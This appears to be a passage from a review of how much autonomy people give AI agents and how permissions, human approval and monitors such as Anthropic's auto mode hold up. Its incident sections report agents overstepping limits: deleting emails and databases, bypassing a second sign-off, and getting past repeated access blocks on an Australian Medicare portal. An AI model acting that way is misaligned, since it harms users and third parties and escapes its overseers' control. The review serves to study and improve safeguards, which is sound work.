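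The rise in automatic approval may have causes besides growing trust. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, so some people may have taken a while to set it up as they wanted. People who distrust the agent may also give up before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the sample.

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without the jump at each new model that would be expected if autonomy depended only on ability. The other is that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled while the staff intervened less, so the extra freedom did not seem to make the results worse.

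The inference is plausible but uncertain, because users were also attempting more ambitious projects and the product was changing every day. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users doubled and many people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Claude itself judged whether the staff's tasks had succeeded. Anthropic also compares the length of turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable.

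Users may also have good reasons for caution even if there is an overhang on average. An agent might handle 99 sessions in 100 well without supervision but delete a customer database in the other one. A user who cannot tell in advance which session will go wrong may sensibly supervise all of them, and would seem to an observer to underrate the agent.

In the data from customers' own software, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Checking every step is less practical when there are hundreds of them, so the work that was hardest to understand got the least supervision. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude also made these classifications, and it sometimes identified a human where there was none, so Anthropic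 treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits.

The agents also limited their own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains its models to ask such questions, and concludes that an agent's autonomy in use is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". A developer could therefore change how much people delegate without changing what the model can do.

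### Who decides what, and who decides how

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at which decisions people hand to Claude. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

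Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People who knew more about the subject delegated more at a time. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. This is evidence against the idea that people delegate mainly because they cannot do the work themselves. An accountant who knows which rules a program must enforce can state them once and let the agent work, while a beginner has to work them out in small steps.

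Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice succeeded verifiably, for example by passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. The researchers compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value, which makes it less likely that experts succeeded more often because they chose easier tasks.

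The study left out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People delegate most in these sessions, so across all uses of the tool they do less of the planning than the 70% figure suggests.

### What organisations report

Surveys cover more than programming, but they record what managers believe. According to figures published in October 2026, 70% of organisations had handed AI decisions or actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier, while only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The figures come from Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers across ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells tools for limiting what software can reach on a network, and its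 report concludes that businesses should limit what AI can reach.

The 70% is weak evidence of broad delegation, because an organisation could truthfully agree after handing over one minor kind of decision, such as which software alerts to ignore. When Illumio asked about specific tasks, far fewer respondents were comfortable: 32% would let AI run security investigations without human review, 29% would let it deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% would let it grant or revoke access. In a survey by Darktrace, another security company, only 14% of security professionals said AI in their operations centres could act independently, including taking some steps to fix problems, while 70% said it could act with human approval.

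The 49% is more worrying than it looks, because 84% of the same respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems. Many of them evidently know in general what their agents do but could not reconstruct a particular incident. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". On this account, agents' authority grows even without competition, because nobody gets round to limiting it.

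A larger survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), provides some evidence of competitive pressure. It covered 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said that their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. This figure overstates how much judgement people have handed over, because it includes robotic process automation, which is ordinary software that repeats fixed steps and that firms have always left to run alone.

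In the same survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive. Of these, 91% also said their company needed more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI. Managers feel the pressure Gwern describes, but most don't want to give in to it completely. Among respondents, 45% named strong governance and access controls as one of their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Of the companies that had moved fast, 25% reported that they had already lost visibility, control or track of what their agents were permitted to do.

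### Losing influence without a takeover

If people keep handing decisions to AI systems, the combined result might be one nobody wanted, even though there was a good reason for handing over each decision. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could permanently disempower humanity without any AI system ever seeking power. The mail assistant whose employer gradually trusts it with meetings and invoices is a small-scale example of the same process.

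Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A coffee company has to please its customers because they have money, and they have money mainly because other companies need their work.

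States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, which has given even harsh rulers a reason to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. Its laws might still promise elections, but it would lose less by ignoring the results.

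Beliefs and customs have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after it ruined the communities that held it.

Each of these systems might correct the others. Voters could, for instance, tax AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would weaken the voters' response. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

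The argument has an important advantage over Carlsmith's because it does not depend on what goals training produces. Even perfectly obedient agents could contribute to the outcome by doing what their own firms or ministries asked. The argument does depend on AI systems becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, and on people failing to coordinate a response.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the second assumption. He points out that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* only make things worse, whereas new technologies have usually provoked opposition that slowed or redirected them. Societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over the outcome. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He expects serious social conflict,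 possibly set off by the mere anticipation of advanced AI, well before anything like a quiet loss of power.

Jedlička makes a good case that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. By his own account, the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also partly an attempt to start the kind of response he complains is missing. His criticism is strongest against the claim that the loss of influence would be "irreversible", since people who see it coming may still be able to undo it while firms and governments need their cooperation.

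### The case that people keep control

The best-known opponents of such forecasts are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and through the choices of people and institutions. They argue that inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products happen at different speeds. For example, a model may improve within months, while a hospital takes years to reorganise its work around it.

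Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI itself determines its future. They predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, for example by monitoring it, auditing it and restricting its access. They present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they correct readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable.

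The cost of mistakes is one reason to expect control to stay with people. A firm saves money by dropping a check if

cost of the check > p × L

where p is the chance that the check would have caught an error, and L is what the error would have cost the firm. Suppose checking a message costs $1 and one check in 200 finds an error. Dropping the checks pays off if an average error costs less than $200, which is probably true of newsletters but not of messages from a hospital's patients.

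Gwern's argument concerns the left side of this inequality, since a slow check costs more when rivals are fast. Better models reduce p. If a check costs $1 and only one in 2,000 finds an error, dropping the checks pays off for errors that cost up to $2,000. People therefore delegate more as models improve, even without competition. But how far p falls depends on reliability, which can lag behind average performance. For this reason, a paper whose co-authors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring the two separately, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). A nightly mail assistant that gets 99% of its 420 weekly decisions right still makes about four mistakes a week.

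Liability raises L because it makes a firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Nandakumara told Zorz that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does. Financial regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia expect firms to name an accountable person, which gives that person a strong reason to want a say in what the agent does. Responsibility is less clear inside companies, however, and 37% of respondents to the Vanson Bourne survey said AI had confused who owns a decision.

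Narayanan and Kapoor now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want institutions to change so that society gets the benefits sooner, whereas some people would be content to leave such bottlenecks in place. If institutions do change, some of the delays that now keep people in control will disappear.

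Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, gives the changes that superintelligent AI may bring as its main reason for rejecting the comparison with earlier technologies.

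### How both accounts fit the data

People have handed routine decisions to AI systems much faster than a timescale of decades would suggest. Users of Claude Code doubled their use of automatic approval within several hundred sessions, and most organisations in Illumio's survey had given up some approvals within a year. But this rapid change was concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of all tool calls by customers' agents in Anthropic's February study. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, which makes errors easy to find. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this difference between fields, but the speed of change within programming suggests that adoption can be quick once errors are easy to find.

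The division of decisions also favours people, at least for now. They mostly decided what to do and left the AI to decide how. Their knowledge still made a large difference to whether the work succeeded. *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns a later stage, when human participation no longer improves the result. If that stage were close in programming, the gap between experts' and novices' success should be shrinking towards zero. However, these data end in April 2026, and newer models can complete considerably longer tasks.

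Other figures fit Kulveit and colleagues' account better. An organisation that can't audit its agents' actions still has formal authority over them but has lost some of its ability to use it. People also supervised agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones, so human control may weaken as agents take on more demanding work, even if nobody decides to give it up.

Neither the usage data nor the surveys test the central step in the economic argument, that firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. Testing it would require comparing how similar firms with different levels of oversight perform over several years. Managers' belief that they need faster approval is evidence of pressure, but 25% of the fast movers in the Vanson Bourne survey had lost some control, so moving fast may harm firms more than moving slowly.

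The argument is probably strongest for states. A government can require every bank in its territory to name a person who answers for an AI system's decisions, so a bank that complies loses nothing to its domestic rivals. But no comparable authority can impose such a rule on rival armies. A state that keeps people in charge of its drones must either rely on its opponents to do the same or accept that its drones may react more slowly than theirs.

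## How well permissions and human approval hold

A state can order its forces to keep a person in charge of every drone, but the order achieves little if the drone's software lets it act without that person's approval. The owner of a mailbox faces the same problem. The owner can block deletion in the harness, which then rejects every command to delete a message, or can write "don't delete anything" in the instructions. The harness passes that sentence to the model along with the rest of the context, and the model may or may not follow it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prohibition typed into a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others".

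When an action needs human approval, the harness stops and a person decides whether to allow it. How well this works depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

### Limits stated in words

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overreach when only their instructions limit them. In its opening example, a user asks an agent which messages in an inbox could be archived or deleted. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. The user had asked only for suggestions, but the agent made the decisions itself. It would still pass a safety test that counted only damage, because the user lost nothing important.

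AuthorizationBench is a benchmark of 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of overreach. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. In one run it posted sensitive code in a reply, then reported the correct fix.

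Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

The forbidden actions were technically possible in the test environment by design, because testing an agent that can't delete files doesn't show whether it would refrain from deleting them. The 19.2% therefore measures the agents' restraint, and a working software block on the listed actions would have reduced the figure to zero.

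The tasks also did not specify which actions were forbidden, so the agents had to infer the limits from the request. Explicit limits can help, as they did for the Gemini models in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This probably overstates the risk in ordinary work, because they built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overreached. But they counted only the listed actions and stopped each run after about five minutes, so they could have missed other kinds of overreach, including any that develop over days.

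They also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If agents overreached at random in 19% of runs, the chance of at least one overreach in three runs would be 1 − 0.81³, or about 47%. The actual figure was 24%. This suggests that an agent tends to repeat its behaviour in the same situation, so a company can learn a lot by testing an agent on the tasks it will do.

### What affects overreach

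Overall, the agents overreached about as often with more reasoning, in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Agents that completed more tasks did not overreach less. These results are evidence against the idea that agents will respect limits better simply by becoming more capable.

The agents overreached more often when they faced an everyday difficulty (23.5% of runs) than when they met malicious text meant to lead them astray (17.6%). The comparison used pairs of similar tasks, one of each kind. The everyday difficulties included vague requests, outdated instructions and approved procedures with extra steps. A company that protects its agents only against attackers would therefore miss many cases of overreach.

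In another set of pairs, the researchers varied whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as a loss of money or private data. The rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 19% in the third, even though the forbidden actions were possible in all three. Each harness has its own system prompt, tools and way of managing the context, so developers can affect how often an agent overreaches without changing the model or its permissions.

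### Agents that ask first

The agents in AuthorizationBench could also consult their principal, played by another language model. They did this before completing the task in 32% of runs, and overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others.

This is a correlation, so asking may not have caused the lower rate. A cautious agent may be more likely both to ask questions and to stay within its authority. The association remained when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but these adjustments can't remove every difference between runs.

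Many of the agents that overreached also contacted the user too late. In 313 runs, an agent both overreached and contacted the user, and in 214 of these it did so only after its first unauthorised action. In the inbox example, asking the user about messages the agent had already deleted would help little.

The simulated user was also unusually strict, because the researchers instructed it to refuse any action on the forbidden list, whatever reason the agent gave. Real people are busier and easier to persuade, so agents that consult them may exceed the original request more often.

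### What people approve

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, responded to an agent's requests. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. The participants used one of three permission designs:

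- With approval of each action, the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- With automated review, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.
- With user-written rules, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

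Rules written in advance gave the weakest protection, even though people can think about them before the agent is waiting for an answer. Participants blocked 60% of the overreach when they approved each action, 54% with automated review and 40% with their own rules. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rules and automated review was less certain.

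Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions under this design. A person had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

For all seven actions, participants were most likely to say yes if they had written their own rules:

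| Action outside the assigned tasks | Approved when participants approved each action | Approved with automated review | Approved with user-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
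| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column includes only participants whose rule for that kind of action was "ask". The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the request, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain the overall result, because more overreach took effect with the rules than without them, even after counting the actions that "never" blocked. Participants may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risky actions, but the study did not test this.

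It is debatable whether an action still counts as overreach once the user has approved it. Yan measured overreach against the assigned tasks, and some participants probably did want the travel insurance. Other approvals are harder to explain by what participants wanted. Before the simulated day began, participants had said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. When the assistant later asked participants with an "ask" rule for permission to take such actions, they approved 24 of 56.

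Stricter rules would also have interfered with the assistant's tasks. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions the assistant needed. However, both actions involving private information were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have prevented them without interfering with the tasks. Participants could not have known this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

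Participants reported feeling similarly high control under all three designs, so this feeling is a poor guide to how much protection a design provides. But no real money or messages were at stake, and participants might have been more careful with their own.

Even a "never" rule works only if software correctly identifies the commands the rule covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort agents' tools by their consequences, so that one rule can apply across many applications. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A mailbox owner who blocks deletion could still lose messages if the software classifies a "clean up" command as something other than deletion.

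### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate does not show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they dislike something.

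Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in a programming study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research company. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

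Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own code, and people may be more careful when a mistake could destroy their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the catch rate fell over a session, as it would if frequent requests wear down people's attention. Yan's participants did much better, blocking 60% of overreach when they approved each action, but they faced only 18 requests, written in plain language. The tasks were also too different for a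 direct comparison.

Suppose a mail assistant attempts 100 unwanted deletions. An owner who catches them at the testers' rate would let about 86 through, and a reviewing model that performs as well as auto mode would let 11 through. A harness that blocks all deletion would let none through, but the owner would have to delete messages by hand.

In auto mode, software enforces each block, but a model decides what to block by interpreting what the user asked for. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, this reviewing model missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes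 changes to live systems themselves.

### What users report

Experiments can't show which failures people encounter in ordinary use. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts about AI agents on the discussion site Reddit, from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way the user did not expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. These were the categories most closely related to limits:

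| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Worked on something outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. Still, users complained more than three times as often about agents that acted without asking as about agents that asked too much.

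The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. The failures participants considered most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice. Approval offers little protection against such failures, because a person can only refuse an action the system presents for approval.

Among participants who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to rewrite the agent's instructions, but they tended to change its permissions when it had exceeded its authority. Changing permissions is a better remedy than rewriting instructions if the agent understood the original instruction and disregarded it.

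Wang and colleagues studied more serious failures in 695 incidents from two public databases. In 261 of them, an agent or chatbot went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In another 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. Highly autonomous systems accounted for 54 of those 60.

All 12 kinds of failure the study identified occurred at both low and high autonomy. More human involvement therefore doesn't eliminate any of them, but it can change their consequences. A person can ignore a bad recommendation but may be unable to undo a bad action the system has already taken. The databases contain only incidents that became public, so they cannot show which kinds of failure are most common.

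### Which limits were missing

In February 2026, an alignment director at Meta connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. Yan recounts that she told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox. According to Wang and colleagues, she repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

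Both the original limit and the attempt to stop the agent consisted of words. Three other safeguards would have helped without requiring a better model. An approval step in the harness would have held each deletion until she agreed to it. A stop button that worked from her phone would have reduced the damage, and a rule that the agent could only move messages to the trash would have made it reversible.

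In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database. The founder had ordered a freeze on all changes, but no limit prevented the agent from running destructive commands.

In other incidents, software limits existed but were not suited to the agent. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to its live systems. In December 2025, its Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, when it should have had its own permissions, limited to the repair. The engineer's access allowed it to bypass the second sign-off. It then decided to delete and rebuild part of the system, and one of Amazon's cloud services went offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

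Excessive permissions also let a coding agent at PocketOS delete the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to read a warning and intervene. The agent had found an access key meant for managing internet domains that could also delete live data. A narrower key would have prevented the deletion, and a backup beyond the agent's reach would have made recovery easier.

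### The Medicare breach

An agent can also harm people who never asked it to do anything. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public areas of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks, according to the entry on the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it opened both public and non-public files.

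Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach based on news reports and OpenAI's own account. The agent used a public interface to run its own instructions on the portal's server, without an account or password. In all, it reached four Australian government systems. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

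The portal's software limits had a weakness that the agent found. OpenAI's harness let the agent keep sending requests after the portal had refused it access. A harness that restricted the agent to approved websites, or paused it after repeated refusals, could have prevented the breach or cut it short. OpenAI also lacked monitoring that would have alerted its staff at the time. Once they knew, a faster way of warning the people affected would have helped. After reading the warning email, the agency that runs Medicare took another four days to inform Australia's cybersecurity agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes messages that show further delays and concern in Canberra.

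In each of these incidents, people could have set at least one of the missing limits before the agent started work. This supports the design-dependence claim, as does the difference the harness made in AuthorizationBench. But limits protect people only if someone chooses the right ones and has a reason to maintain them. The alignment director could have changed the permissions on her own mailbox. The Australian government could repair its portal, but it had no control over OpenAI's harness and did not know the agent was running.

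## Designs and rules meant to limit agency

If agency depends on design, as the design-dependence claim holds, people should be able to design systems with less of it. A limit in a harness only helps if the people who run the harness put it there, so some researchers would limit agency earlier, by building capable systems that have no goals to pursue. Others would keep agents but give them smaller tasks or less autonomy. Lawmakers and companies have begun to write such limits into rules.

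### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a capable system without goals comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers have copied two human abilities, understanding the world and acting on it, although scientific work such as generating hypotheses and designing experiments needs only the first. They call their alternative Scientist AI. LawZero says agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and it aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

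The core of the system is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but of which words come next in a text. It can therefore correctly predict the words of a false claim that people often repeat.

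LawZero therefore wants to change the training data. Suppose a supplier writes "Your invoice is overdue". The data would record as fact only that the supplier wrote those words on a certain date. The Predictor would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis and estimate its probability from the message and all the other evidence. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics would count as facts in their own right. LawZero calls this contextualization, and its purpose is to stop the system from picking up human drives by imitating human writing. For example, the Predictor would be trained to explain why people write about wanting to survive instead of writing as they do.

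The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from fixed initial assumptions and updating them on all the data:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, y is the statement, x is the context of the question and D is the training data.

Developers must also ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers when they train it. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A Predictor could learn to do something similar if its developers rewarded it for the accuracy of its published forecasts, because making the world more predictable would earn it more reward. LawZero's developers are not even allowed to use that accuracy to choose between two versions of the Predictor. They can add later events to the data only for a new training run. This rules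 out reinforcement learning on real-world results, a method behind much of the recent progress in agents.

### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on how likely this training is to go wrong:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety check on its answers, would raise the risk of some chosen harm by more than a set amount. They sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

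The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

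The calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that had learned to underestimate the harm of flattery might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with changes to the network that barely affect its loss. They expect C to be small because training never rewards consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with a similar loss, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

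The theorem also defines danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth, so an honest Predictor may call a toxic chemical safe if nothing in the data suggests that it is toxic. A system might also know more than it reports. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that rewarding true answers may still produce an agent that behaves dishonestly in situations unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues' design can reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, whose probabilities affect the final answer. They concede that this solves only part of the problem.

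The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical, and the engineering is at an early stage. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

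### Using a predictor to check an agent

LawZero's first product is likely to be a guardrail for other companies' models. Before an answer goes out, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases it (p₁) with the probability if the system withholds it (p₀):

increase in risk = ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability to "yes" and a 30% probability to harm resulting from the release of this answer. If the probability of harm were otherwise 1%, the increase in log-odds would be −0.85 − (−4.60), or 3.75. If that is above the designers' threshold, the system returns "noprediction".

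The same calculation can apply to an agent's actions. If a mail assistant proposes to delete a thousand messages, the guardrail would estimate how likely the owner is to lose something important, and the harness would block the command if the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) considers an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining the Predictor with other checks that are at least partly independent of it. When Anthropic's auto mode missed overreach, it had usually misjudged whether the user had consented. A Predictor might estimate this more honestly, but only if its designers thought to count acting without consent as a harm.

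Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of a mail assistant's 420 weekly decisions increases the risk by 0.01 on this scale, which is well below any sensible threshold. If the increases add, they total 4.2 over the week, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 67. Bengio and colleagues say developers must separately check or assume that the total stays acceptable.

A guardrail can block an action after the agent has chosen a command and before the harness carries it out. Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. An assistant that stops halfway through rescheduling a hospital's appointments could leave patients with no appointment, so it would need a cautious fallback, such as handing the list to a receptionist. A guardrail also requires extra computation for every action, will sometimes block useful ones, and protects people only from agents whose operators install it.

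### Putting the predictor in a loop

As with any accurate world model, anyone could turn a good Predictor into an agent with a short program:

```
repeat until the bill is paid:
    for each available action A:
        ask: "If the assistant does A, will the bill be paid by Friday?"
    carry out the action with the highest probability
```

Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their guarantees concern goals that arise inside the Predictor, and they leave the safety of agents built on it to later work. Their design would still make an agent's goal easier to find. Højmark and colleagues had to train copies of o3 on fictional documents to discover how closely it followed its grader. In the program above, the goal is a line of code that an auditor can read. This would help a company that wants to know its agent's goal, but it would not restrain someone who writes a harmful goal and leaves out the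 guardrail. If Scientist AI works, it will undermine the technical version of the inevitability claim by showing that great ability can come without goals. It would not affect the economic version, because people would have the same reasons to build the loop.

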